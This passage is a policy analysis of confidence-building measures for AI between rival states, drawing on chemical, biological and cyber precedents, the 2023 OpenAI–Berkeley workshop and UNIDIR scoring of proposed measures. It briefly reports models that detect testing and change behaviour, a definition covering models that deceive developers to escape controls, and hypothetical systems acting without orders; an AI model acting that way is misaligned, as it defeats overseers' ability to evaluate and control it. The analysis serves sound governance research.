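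Few officials regularly read the returns that other states submit. At a workshop in 2024, the secretariat polled about 60 of the officials who prepare the returns. Only 7%, or about four people, regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59% rarely or never did. Officials who attend a workshop are probably more interested than most, so overall readership may be even lower. In the same poll, 77% said some kind of collective discussion of the returns would be useful.

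Researchers outside government could do some of this reading, but only if states let them. In 2025 states let only other governments read 65% of the 102 returns, which left about 36 open to the public. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list restricted access among the factors that have limited the system, along with low participation, doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) records calls from delegations for more public returns. It also records that longer forms give readers more to work with but deter the states that find them hardest to fill in. Any AI reporting scheme would face the same dilemma. Bhutan's delegation argued that the main obstacle for small states was a lack of resources rather than political will.

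Feakes named another obstacle, which matters more for AI. In many countries the official who prepares the return has no legal authority to demand information from the bodies that hold it. An official who had to report AI incidents would likewise depend on labs to volunteer the information.

Negotiations on a binding biological weapons protocol, which would have allowed visits to laboratories and factories, collapsed in 2001 when the US government rejected the draft. American drug companies had opposed routine visits, and US negotiators gave the risk to confidential business information as one of their reasons. Chemical companies faced a similar threat from inspectors but supported inspections. One possible explanation for the difference is that a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and anyone who left with a few cells could grow more. Developers of closed AI models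 likewise fear that an inspector could leave with a copy of their parameters.

Talks under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still run on consensus, so a single state can stop them. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes at the annual meeting that December. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the meeting was planned for three days but closed on the first after procedural objections from Russia.

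A separate working group has made more progress. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the group provisionally agreed its text on the returns in August 2026, although the text will count only if states accept the whole package. The last scheduled week of talks begins on 7 December 2026. The package includes a scientific advisory body whose experts would serve as individuals rather than as national representatives. Delegates discussed having these experts declare conflicts of interest, but did not settle what should happen to someone who concealed one. An advisory panel on AI would face conflicts of interest immediately, because many of the people who understand the leading models work for the companies that sell them.

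### Cyber security

In cyber security, technical cooperation preceded diplomacy. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers, and the US Defense Department responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University. Many countries later set up national computer emergency response teams, which collect reports of attacks, warn network owners and help them recover. Teams in different countries often exchange warnings without going through diplomats.

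The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the United States, adopted its first voluntary cyber CBMs in December 2013. Each government agreed to name a contact point and to supply contact details for the national bodies that manage incidents, which in many countries are the response teams. Puscas's 2024 report highlights a measure meant to prevent misunderstandings caused by a lack of agreed terms. Under it, governments share lists of their national terminology, with a common glossary as a longer-term goal. Notices about AI incidents would need a similar glossary.

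Governments drafted the OSCE measures themselves, but technical teams contributed a working network that the diplomats could build on. This network later inspired proposals for an AI incident-response body. It was still vulnerable to politics. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the international association of response teams, FIRST, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, which narrowed the technical channel just as the danger of misunderstanding grew.

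Companies and non-profit groups found it harder to take part at the United Nations, where a working group on cyber security open to all member states met from 2021 to 2025. Governments argued for months about access and settled the rules in April 2022. Organisations that already had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend. Any other organisation had to apply, and a single state could block it without publicly explaining why. Before the July 2022 session, Russia blocked 27 organisations and Ukraine blocked five.

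The excluded organisations could join informal consultations held by the group's chair, but not the formal sessions. The governments nevertheless set up a global directory of contact points in 2024 and adopted a final report by consensus in July 2025. The voluntary measures they agreed on included strengthening cooperation with the private sector.

This outcome counts against the strongest claim for inclusion, that states cannot agree on CBMs without outside experts present. It is weaker evidence about whether experts improve the quality of CBMs, because a directory of officials' telephone numbers requires little technical knowledge to design, whereas a rule about which AI malfunctions to report requires a great deal. The rule on objections also distorted the advice the group heard. A government could exclude critics and experts from a rival country while leaving in organisations it liked,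 and other states could not stop it. If states use a similar rule for CBMs on AI, a lab's access may depend on its home government's relations with other states.

### The EU AI Act as a source of lessons

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict requirements on others, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) argues that both the law and the way the EU wrote it could help states design CBMs for military AI.

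The EU began with a coordinated plan in 2018 and then appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to work out principles. A second body, the Global Tech Panel, connected the civilian discussion with security policy. Together, the two bodies brought technical experts, industry leaders, policymakers and security professionals into the process. The European Commission proposed a risk-based approach in 2020, and negotiations on the law lasted from 2021 to 2023. Outside experts therefore gave their views before governments had fixed their positions on a text, earlier in the process than chemical manufacturers did.

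Romansky regards the process itself as a confidence-building measure, because repeated consultation made the participants' intentions clearer to one another. The risk categories also made regulation more predictable, since developers can tell early which rules a product will face. Drawing on this process, she recommends that states in talks on military AI first develop a shared understanding of the risks and then look for ways to reduce them. They should also give expert groups a formal role and clear direction, and eventually create a body that gathers information and spreads good practice. She suggests that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, could convene the experts.

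Romansky finds only two bodies in military AI that come close to the EU's expert groups. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has 18 commissioners and about 40 experts, but it does not involve industry or experts from key states. Romansky coordinates the Commission, so her criticism that it stayed too separate from official talks in 2024 is worth taking seriously. The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which UNIDIR runs in partnership with Microsoft, has 21 members from government, industry and academia.

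Romansky also borrows a distinction from research on EU policy between "front-door regulation", in which companies advise officials openly through panels, and "back-door regulation", in which the products companies build shape the standards and the public sees less of the process. Keeping labs out of the drafting of a CBM therefore does not remove their influence over it. For example, if the only practical way to log a model's actions is the way its developer already logs them, the developer has in effect decided what the agreement requires for logging.

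The comparison has serious limits, some of which Romansky sets out herself. Defence remains a matter for the member states, so the Act does not cover AI developed exclusively for military purposes, which is what military CBMs would have to concentrate on. The member states also disagree about military AI. Austria has supported a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while France stresses the importance of AI for its strategic autonomy. Members also continue to claim exemptions from EU rules on grounds of national security.

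The EU also has institutions that rival powers such as the United States and China do not share. The Commission can propose a law, a majority of governments can outvote the rest, courts can enforce the result, and companies comply because they want to sell to a very large market. Romansky replies that EU members reached agreement despite wide differences in military strength and security concerns, but those members were not preparing to fight one another. She infers from the way the process was organised that it built trust, but she did not measure trust before and after, so it remains unclear whether the same process would reduce suspicion between adversaries. Her advice to consult early and in a structured way still makes sense for a government that needs to find out what its own labs can report.

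### How well the comparisons fit AI

How much an outsider can check depends on the technology, and on this point AI differs from chemistry more than from the other two.

| Technology | What an outsider can examine | How easily it spreads | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ingredients | Fixed plants, production records and samples | Slowly, since large quantities need supplies and factories | Companies in many countries |
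| Biological agents | Laboratories and equipment, although cultures can be small | Quickly, since a few cells can grow into many | Universities, hospitals, companies and governments |
| Cyber weapons | Mostly traces left after an attack | Very quickly, since anyone with a copy can use it | Governments, criminals and security firms |
| AI models | Responses of a version the developer provides, and data centres from outside | Very quickly, once someone has the parameters | A few leading labs, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |

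A chemical inspection that finds nothing at a plant gives lasting assurance, because moving production elsewhere takes time and leaves evidence. Testing one AI model gives no such assurance about hidden copies. Romansky points out that AI systems are hard to assess even when they are part of a physical weapon, but she adds that CBMs can work by exchanging information without verification. The biological returns partly support her view. Over a hundred governments exchange unverified information through them, but so few officials read it that it probably has little effect on governments' suspicions of each other.

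AI has one advantage over the chemical case, which is that it has only a few leading developers, whereas the organisers at Canberra needed the support of an industry with thousands of companies. The leading AI developers could agree on a format for incident reports in a few meetings. But this concentration also gives each of them more power, since one leading lab's refusal would leave a much larger gap than one chemical company's would have.

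Four cases cannot show how often outside partners improve an agreement. Researchers keep writing about the Canberra conference because a successful treaty followed, and they seldom write about conferences that produced no agreement. Other cases could also suggest different lessons. Romansky cites the 1997 treaty against landmines, which countries such as Canada and Norway pushed through with the help of civil society groups despite resistance from major military powers. Supporters can fairly call that treaty a success, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and those are the states a crisis measure for AI most needs to cover.

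The chemical inspections show that companies will sometimes open commercial plants to foreign inspectors, and the UN cyber group shows that governments can agree without the organisations they shut out. But to estimate how much difference participation makes, researchers would have to compare many negotiations, including some that failed even though industry took part.

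## The 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop and the measures it designed

In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California invited people from AI labs, government, academia and civil society to design confidence-building measures for foundation models. Earlier proposals, such as Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement, mostly concerned military systems. The organisers wanted to cover commercial models too, with measures that either labs or governments could carry out.

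Participants heard presentations and then worked in breakout groups. They drew on personal experience, historical examples and confidence-building measures from other fields, according to a September 2023 summary by Shoker and colleagues. They proposed measures but did not test them.

### Who took part and what they left out

The proceedings name 23 authors. Just over half came from the two hosts, five from OpenAI and seven from Berkeley. Two worked at Anthropic, two at Hugging Face and one at Microsoft. The other six worked at research organisations: the Center for a New American Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Institute for Security and Technology, and Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI. Shoker and colleagues state that the paper does not represent the views of any author's organisation, so an OpenAI employee's support for incident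 sharing did not commit OpenAI to share anything.

Some participants chose to remain anonymous. None of the named authors listed a government, a humanitarian organisation or a disarmament campaign as their employer, and none worked for a Chinese or Russian institution. Readers cannot tell how many officials attended, which countries they served or what they objected to.

A workshop like this can show what measures informed people devise, but not whether rival governments would accept them, especially when nearly all the named institutions are American or British. OpenAI, one of the hosts, was also a developer with a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, and the proposed measures include none. This does not prove that OpenAI steered the outcome, since academics and officials often have their own reasons to prefer voluntary measures.

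The participants concentrated on three harms: human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation caused by misperceptions that foundation models make worse. Shoker and colleagues left out cyber risks, arguing that the subject deserved its own forum and pointing to existing work by NATO, the UN and the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manuals on international law in cyberspace. Leaving out cyber risks kept the task manageable but excluded a plausible source of crises, such as the intrusion into a power company's network in the worked example above.

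The organisers acknowledged in their September summary that each measure still needed a roadmap, including a division of roles between the public and private sectors. The table gives a likely division, inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | What rivals might misjudge | What a lab must supply | What only a state can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Who or what took a threatening action | An explanation of what its model did | An official with authority to answer, and a statement of intent |
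| Incident sharing | Whether a failure was an accident | Logs and a description of the failure | Reports on military systems, and an undertaking to notify the rival |
| System cards | What a model can do and what it is for | Test results and known weaknesses | Equivalent documents for military systems |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Whether a video or document is genuine | Marks in its models' output, and tools to detect them | A promise to mark official AI-generated material |
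| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | How models fail and how the other side would respond | Access to models and staff who understand them | Officials who know the real crisis procedures |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | How well a model refuses dangerous requests | Test questions and results | Permission to share legally controlled information |

### Crisis hotlines

A hotline for AI would help a government explain who or what was responsible for an apparently hostile act. If an American AI system sent drones towards Chinese ships without orders, engineers would first establish what the system was doing. An American official would then call a Chinese counterpart to say that the movement was unintended and explain how it was being stopped. The Chinese official would pass the message to commanders before they decided how to respond. Lawfare describes another possible use, in which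 a lab in a third country loses control of an advanced system and Washington and Beijing have only minutes to coordinate.

Only a government can say whether it ordered an attack, but if a commercial model was involved, the official making the call might depend on the lab for every technical detail. A rushed, wrong explanation could do more damage than a short delay, so the lab would need staff on call who could distinguish what they knew from what they suspected.

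The 2023 balloon crisis showed that a working communication line may go unused. After the United States shot down the balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to NHPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Reuters' *China says it declined phone call with U.S. over balloon incident* (2023) reported that Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, confirmed the refusal on 9 February and said the Americans had not created "an appropriate atmosphere".

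The workshop paper's explanations of the refusal come from The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023). Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told the newspaper that the Chinese military did not want to make American patrols in the South China Sea easier. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, emphasised the fear of being blamed for a mistake or of taking bad news to superiors. Both men were Americans inferring Chinese motives from outside. A different kind of channel might help if Chinese officers are afraid to speak without instructions, but it probably would not if their leaders want the Americans to stay nervous.

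Green recalled a similar case from 2001, when President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach the Chinese president after a mid-air collision. But *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) also describes a successful call. In autumn 2020, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, used the defence telephone link to reassure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Unofficial Track 2 contacts had already passed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. The paper suggests that China welcomed the call because it feared imminent American military action. If that is right, China might answer a call about an AI system that seemed to be attacking, even if it would not answer one about a lesser incident, although a single success is weak evidence.

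Freeman and McFarland discuss a text-based line, on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. A lab's engineers could also check the wording of a technical explanation before it was sent. Existing channels are poorly suited to fast-moving incidents. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice, and the current lines lack staff with AI expertise.

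*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* suggests that hotlines might work only if both sides saw the risks of foundation models similarly and believed that CBMs reduced them. It also warns that, with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communications between the other two.

Military contacts have since recovered. The American and Chinese defence chiefs held a call after their presidents met in November 2023, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Xinhua reported in *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026) that a working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that American officials have also announced plans for an AI incident line. But such meetings are poor evidence that either side would answer in a crisis, because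 Freeman and McFarland found that China often negotiates channels after one crisis and suspends contact in the next.

### What counts as an AI incident

Industries such as aviation and health care share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The workshop proceedings cite a military case to show why this might help with AI. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship off Singapore, killing ten sailors. New touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed to the accident. Other navies with similar controls could learn from a report of the accident without knowing anything about the ship's weapons.

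For AI, a lab would have to notice a failure and decide whether it qualified for reporting. It would then preserve the logs, remove information it could not share and send a report to other labs, a government or a common database. The recipients would check the report and warn anyone at risk. Participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, possibly focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour. The public AI incident databases available in April 2023 relied mostly on news reports, which are unlikely to cover a failure that only the developer has seen. Voluntary initiatives still did most of the reporting in 2026, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

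Participants did not settle which events to report, but they saw a possible distinction between a dangerous new capability, such as designing a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. A lab can discover a capability in testing before anyone has used it, so a rule that covered only harm would leave that discovery out. But a rule that covered every worrying test result could require a lab to tell a rival government what its newest model can do.

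Legislators have since defined AI incidents for domestic use, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" that lead to harm such as death, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also requires actual harm. California's SB 53 also covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. New York adopted California's definition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged "near harm" as well.

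None of these definitions was designed for relations between rival states. Imagine that a model wrongly warned an air force of an incoming missile, and its fighters took off and returned an hour later without hurting anyone. A rival watching on radar might think an attack had begun. The OECD would not count this as an incident, because it caused none of the harms listed in the definition, yet it is the sort of event that states should explain to each other under a CBM. Governments could instead agree to report any AI failure that another state might observe and mistake for a deliberate act. That would require judgement, but it would spare them many minor reports.

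The legal deadlines are also too slow for a crisis. The EU allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days in other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A government that had just seen foreign fighters take off would want an explanation within minutes. An agreement could require a brief initial notice, followed by a technical explanation once the lab had examined its logs.

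Even with a clear definition, incidents are hard to count and detect. If the same model fails in a thousand places, one country might report a single fault and another a thousand incidents, which would make the second look far more dangerous. Labs also miss failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A lab that reports no incidents may therefore just not have been told about them.

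### Why anyone would report

A lab that reports an incident may lose customers, face lawsuits or show competitors where its model is weak, while the benefits go largely to others. Governments also risk revealing military weaknesses. The workshop participants recognised this problem but did not solve it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting may work better for risks that everyone wants to reduce, or when the people reporting have some legal protection. It also suggests combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Rival states plausibly share an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons and preventing false alarms about nuclear attack.

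Aviation rules offer a way to reduce the risks to those who report incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, describes how EU aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports with a non-punitive approach to the people who file them. The rules also require authorities to remove identifying details. A government could offer similar protection to its own labs, but it could not stop a foreign military from exploiting a weakness described in a report. Reports shared across borders would therefore probably have to contain less information than those a lab sent to its own government.

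### Protecting trade secrets and users' privacy

A detailed incident report might include a user's conversations, the developer's hidden instructions to the model and how its safeguards work. The workshop paper lists methods that other industries use to protect sensitive information: anonymisation, encryption, trusted third parties, limits on access, non-disclosure agreements and security audits.

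These methods protect against different dangers. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading a report in transit, but it cannot stop the recipient from misusing it. A trusted intermediary could reduce that risk by passing on only a short finding. Non-disclosure agreements may work between two companies in the same country, but they would be very hard for a company to enforce against a foreign intelligence service.

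Anonymisation is also difficult. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. This protects people and companies but leaves readers with less detail to learn from. Only a few labs build the most capable models, so even a vague description might identify the developer.

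Removing names would also defeat the purpose of a crisis notice, because a government that suspects an attack needs to know whose model failed. Engineers can work on preventing a type of failure without that information, so states would probably need both an anonymous report that many labs could study later and a confidential one that named the system and went straight to the affected government. The confidential report could still omit customers' names and the contents of their conversations.

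### A response body modelled on cyber emergency teams

Participants suggested that a multilateral body might be needed to collect reports, and compared it to the computer emergency response teams described above. Its staff would check each lab's report, ask for missing logs and judge how urgent it was. They would then remove sensitive details, warn other labs and perhaps help with the repair. If the event might look like an attack, they would alert officials in both countries.

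Shoker and colleagues note that such work requires money, a reliable third party and enough staff to process reports and check their quality. Participants considered placing new offices inside existing government agencies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and its foreign equivalents, and creating international institutions. Two breakout groups discussed the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, and noted that the analogy could be problematic.

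The comparison with cyber emergency teams has weaknesses too. When one of these teams finds a flaw in a widely used program, its warning helps everyone who runs the program, including users in rival countries. A failure in one lab's closed model may not occur in another lab's, so the other lab may learn less from it. An AI response body would also be as exposed to politics as FIRST was in 2022.

A simpler option from the workshop is informal meetings between labs that already have professional relationships, which could start without a treaty or a new organisation. But these labs are likely to be on the same side of a rivalry, so the meetings might improve safety without reassuring the other side.

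### System cards and published procedures

System cards address uncertainty about what a model can do. The developer publishes the card when it releases the model, so outsiders can learn something about the model's abilities without having access to it. The card usually doesn't contain enough information to copy the model.

The workshop proceedings recommend that cards for military systems cover how people use the system and whether they are likely to rely on it too much. They mention a 2021 report to the UN Security Council that described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. The description caused considerable controversy because outsiders could not be sure what the drone had done and what its operators had. A card could have stated which functions the drone could perform without a person, but not which mode the operators had selected that day.

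Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that cards are hard to verify when they describe a version the public cannot use. They also acknowledge that developers often put cards on websites for programmers and write them in language that policymakers struggle to follow. A diplomat might need an expert to explain whether a 60% test score was alarming. Publication also remains uneven. According to a September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year.

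States unwilling to describe their military AI systems could instead publish how they test them, what minimum standards they require or which capabilities need special approval. They could reveal even less by naming only the officials who approve such systems. The workshop proceedings credit the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with some progress toward this kind of disclosure. A rival would learn who was responsible and what the rules were, but would still have to trust that the rules were followed.

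### Content provenance and watermarks

A false video of a leader ordering a surrender or an attack could mislead an army before anyone had time to check it. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling soldiers to surrender. Workshop participants also worried about fakes that can hold a conversation, and about series of fakes that are released over time and mixed with real events to create a believable false history.

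Provenance methods record where content came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops standards for these methods. Under its method, software attaches a record to an image and links the two cryptographically, so a viewer can detect later tampering. The record can include which AI model created the image and how people later edited it.

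A watermark puts the signal into the content itself. An image generator can add a pattern that people do not notice, and a text generator can embed sequences of words or word fragments that would rarely occur by chance. The lab has to build the watermark into its generator and give others access to a detector that looks for the signal. Governments can promise to mark any AI-generated material they use in diplomacy or security work. Shoker and colleagues point out that a state could make this promise unilaterally.

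In 2023, they warned that some image watermarks did not survive JPEG compression, which shrinks image files. That warning is now partly out of date. According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), compression and similar changes make detection less accurate but seldom erase a watermark entirely. Deliberate attacks are more effective. Some remove a watermark, while others add a valid one to an image that never had it.

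Forgery could be especially dangerous in a crisis. A government that had bombed a hospital might add an AI watermark to genuine footage of the attack, then dismiss the footage as fake. Older watermarking methods tended to resist either removal or forgery but not both, according to *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026). Its new method achieved 99% accuracy after attempts at removal and 96.3% after attempts at forgery. Those figures apply to the attacks tested, and a state could develop others. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) still describe existing techniques as vulnerable to both kinds of attack and propose another design to resist them.

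Better watermarks would not ensure that developers use them. Shoker and colleagues expected some small developers to lack the resources for watermarking and others to fear annoying customers. They also noted that states often value deniability, so a government planning a deception could use a model that adds no watermark. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a video is real. Provenance records are most useful when a government wants to prove that a message is its own.

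### Joint red teaming and table-top exercises

In a joint red-teaming exercise, a lab lets outside participants test a model. They record which requests produce dangerous answers, repeat those requests and discuss what the failures mean. Shoker and colleagues observe that this often requires little background in machine learning. A diplomat could therefore take part and see a model's weaknesses firsthand, which might correct both exaggerated fears and excessive confidence.

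The workshop proceedings cite Locked Shields, an annual cyber defence exercise hosted by a NATO centre, as evidence that countries can hold large technical exercises together. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. But an exercise organised by a military alliance is weak evidence that the alliance's rivals would join one. The proceedings also acknowledge that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.

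Three years after the workshop, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described AI tests in both the United States and China as "nascent, largely nonstandardized, and technically complex". It suggested that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, with clear limits on what each side shares. They could, for example, agree on how to record a failure without testing each other's military models.

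Table-top exercises address a different uncertainty, which is how another government would behave in a crisis. Organisers describe an event, participants say what they would do, and the organisers then reveal the consequences and add complications. Founders Pledge, a charitable organisation, describes one such exercise in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Experts from AI companies, governments and militaries met at the Center for a New American Security and imagined a confrontation between the United States and China in which autonomous systems crowded the area, an aircraft carrier group arrived, and war seemed close. The participants had to consider which guardrails could still prevent a war.

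Labs can help make such scenarios realistic by explaining which failures are plausible and how long a diagnosis would take. Officials have to supply the procedures, such as who may order a drone to withdraw, but they may hide or misstate them because accurate answers would help an opponent plan. The workshop proceedings suggested the UN's disarmament research institute as a possible host for a red-teaming exercise. Rivals might find it easier to accept than a NATO centre.

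### Dataset and evaluation sharing

Labs train models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. The workshop proposed that one lab collect examples of dangerous requests and share them with other labs. Each lab would test its own model on them, count the refusals and correct the failures. Using the same requests would make the results easier to compare, and small labs could test their models without hiring a large group of experts.

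This measure mainly builds trust between labs and makes it harder for terrorists to get help. A government could not use it to learn whether a rival was preparing to attack. It could still reassure states if their labs exchanged results across borders, because each state would have some evidence that the other's commercial models did not freely help people build weapons.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* notes that American export controls restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many labs avoid controlled information in their tests. It adds that refusals protect only against dangers developers already know about, and a future model might discover a harmful compound that nobody had thought to include. The paper favours starting early by sharing public but hard-to-find information, because sharing could become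 riskier if models took on a greater role in biochemical discovery.

Evaluation results have become harder to interpret since 2023. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell whether they are being tested or used normally, and can change their behaviour accordingly. A model might therefore refuse every request in a shared test but answer some of them for a customer. Developers could also train a model to pass the shared questions without making it safer in general. Labs would need to keep some questions secret and compare test results with evidence from actual use.

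### Who would run the measures and why states would join

According to the workshop proceedings, policymakers cannot easily reassure another country about AI capabilities that they do not know exist within their own borders. More frequent discussions with labs and researchers could help, but these had been sporadic and depended on volunteers with the time to organise them.

Participants also struggled to find incentives for states. They proposed giving countries that accepted monitoring access to AI testing facilities first, and later to data and subsidies for new companies. Shoker and colleagues conceded that access to data might not be enough for countries that already have plenty, such as the United States and China. These are also the two countries whose participation matters most. Militarily weaker states might refuse if they believed that openness would expose their weaknesses and leave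 stronger rivals ahead.

The participants recommended research on how policymakers see the risks of foundation models, and wanted incentives to reflect each country's values. Governments have since been surveyed and consulted directly.

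## What governments and stakeholders say in surveys and consultations

The 2023 workshop could not show which measures states would accept. UNIDIR asked states directly in late May 2024, at a closed workshop where delegates from selected countries in every UN regional group discussed and scored ten possible CBMs for AI. Puscas published the list and scores in the 2024 report for UNIDIR.

### How states scored ten measures

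Six of the ten measures came in two versions, so delegates scored 16 options. They rated each option from 1 to 4 on acceptability (whether governments could agree to it and carry it out) and on impact (how much good it would do). The table lists the averages. Its last column is an inference from how each option would work.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | Few |
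| Share good practice on writing such strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 | Few |
| Hold Track 2 exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 | Researchers |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 | Companies and researchers |
| Bring experts together on proliferation and misuse | 3.5 | 3.4 | Companies and researchers |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 | Few |
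| Hold military talks on uses of AI other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 | Few |
| Pay for training in legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 | Few |
| Strengthen national controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 | Few |
| Support civilian research on AI safety | 3.3 | 2.8 | Researchers |
| Agree on principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | Few |
| Hold expert talks on AI safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 | Companies and researchers |
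| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 | Few |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | Few |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 | Few |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 | Few |

The most acceptable options differed from those that delegates expected to do the most good. A promise to write a national AI strategy ranked first for acceptability but joint sixth for impact, while principles or limits for high-risk uses ranked first for impact but eleventh for acceptability. Puscas suggests that writing a strategy is politically easy for a government, whereas agreeing to limits implies a commitment. Regular military talks about escalation scored well on both measures, perhaps because they commit a government only to talking.

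Across all 16 options, the correlation between the acceptability and usefulness scores is about 0.47, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. Most of that correlation comes from the proposed UN expert group, which finished last on both scores. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.1, so among the other 15 options, acceptability was almost unrelated to how useful delegates thought an option was.

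The five options that depend on companies or researchers averaged 3.4 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the other eleven. Delegates seem to have found work with outside experts easy to accept but no more useful than the alternatives, although the gaps are small. Civilian research on AI safety scored only 2.8 for impact, perhaps because it may make systems safer without giving rivals any evidence of a state's intentions.

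Puscas does not report how many delegates voted. If there were 20, a single delegate who changed a score from 3 to 1 would lower the average by 0.1, which is the gap between many neighbouring options in the table. The report does not name the countries either, so readers cannot tell whether the United States or China took part. Puscas calls the results illustrative and accepts that a larger group might have answered differently.

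The list also omits much of what the 2023 workshop proposed. Delegates did not separately score crisis hotlines, system cards or watermarks, and incident reporting appears only as a topic on which scientists might exchange good practice. In the discussion, however, participants suggested that states could cooperate on incident reporting and on a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. The scores therefore provide little information about the measures for which governments would most need the labs.

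Delegates were least keen on new institutions. Small delegations struggle to staff existing meetings, and one view was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some delegates still gave new institutions high scores. The general reluctance counts against the 2023 idea of a dedicated body for AI incidents, at least as a first step.

Participants also discussed whether the lack of an agreed definition of AI would delay any measure. Some pointed to outer space, where states developed CBMs without agreeing on what a space weapon is. Participants disagreed on where to begin. Regional CBMs had worked well in cyber security, but small groups might settle on local standards that nobody could later extend to the rest of the world. Several participants wanted an inclusive process with training and technical help, so that countries that do not develop AI could take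 part. Others wanted scientists to help with the drafting.

### Voluntary measures and binding law

Some of these scores probably reflect an older dispute over whether CBMs help or hinder a treaty. Governments have argued about this in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and Puscas observes that each government's statements on CBMs match its general position in those talks.

Supporters of a treaty worry that CBMs could take its place. In 2022 ten delegations, including those of Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a roadmap to a binding protocol and stressed that CBMs should not substitute for one. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, made the same point in a working paper that Venezuela submitted that year. In March 2023 Pakistan proposed its own legal instrument and argued that CBMs are meaningful alongside binding rules, which they complement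 but do not replace.

The United Kingdom argued in the same month that a binding instrument could not adequately replace CBMs and risk mitigation. It added that CBMs would not prevent a later treaty, and that states would still need them to implement one. Türkiye wanted a step-by-step approach that prioritised CBMs to create better conditions for progress. Russia's working paper of July 2022 refers simply to the role of CBMs in regional and global collective security.

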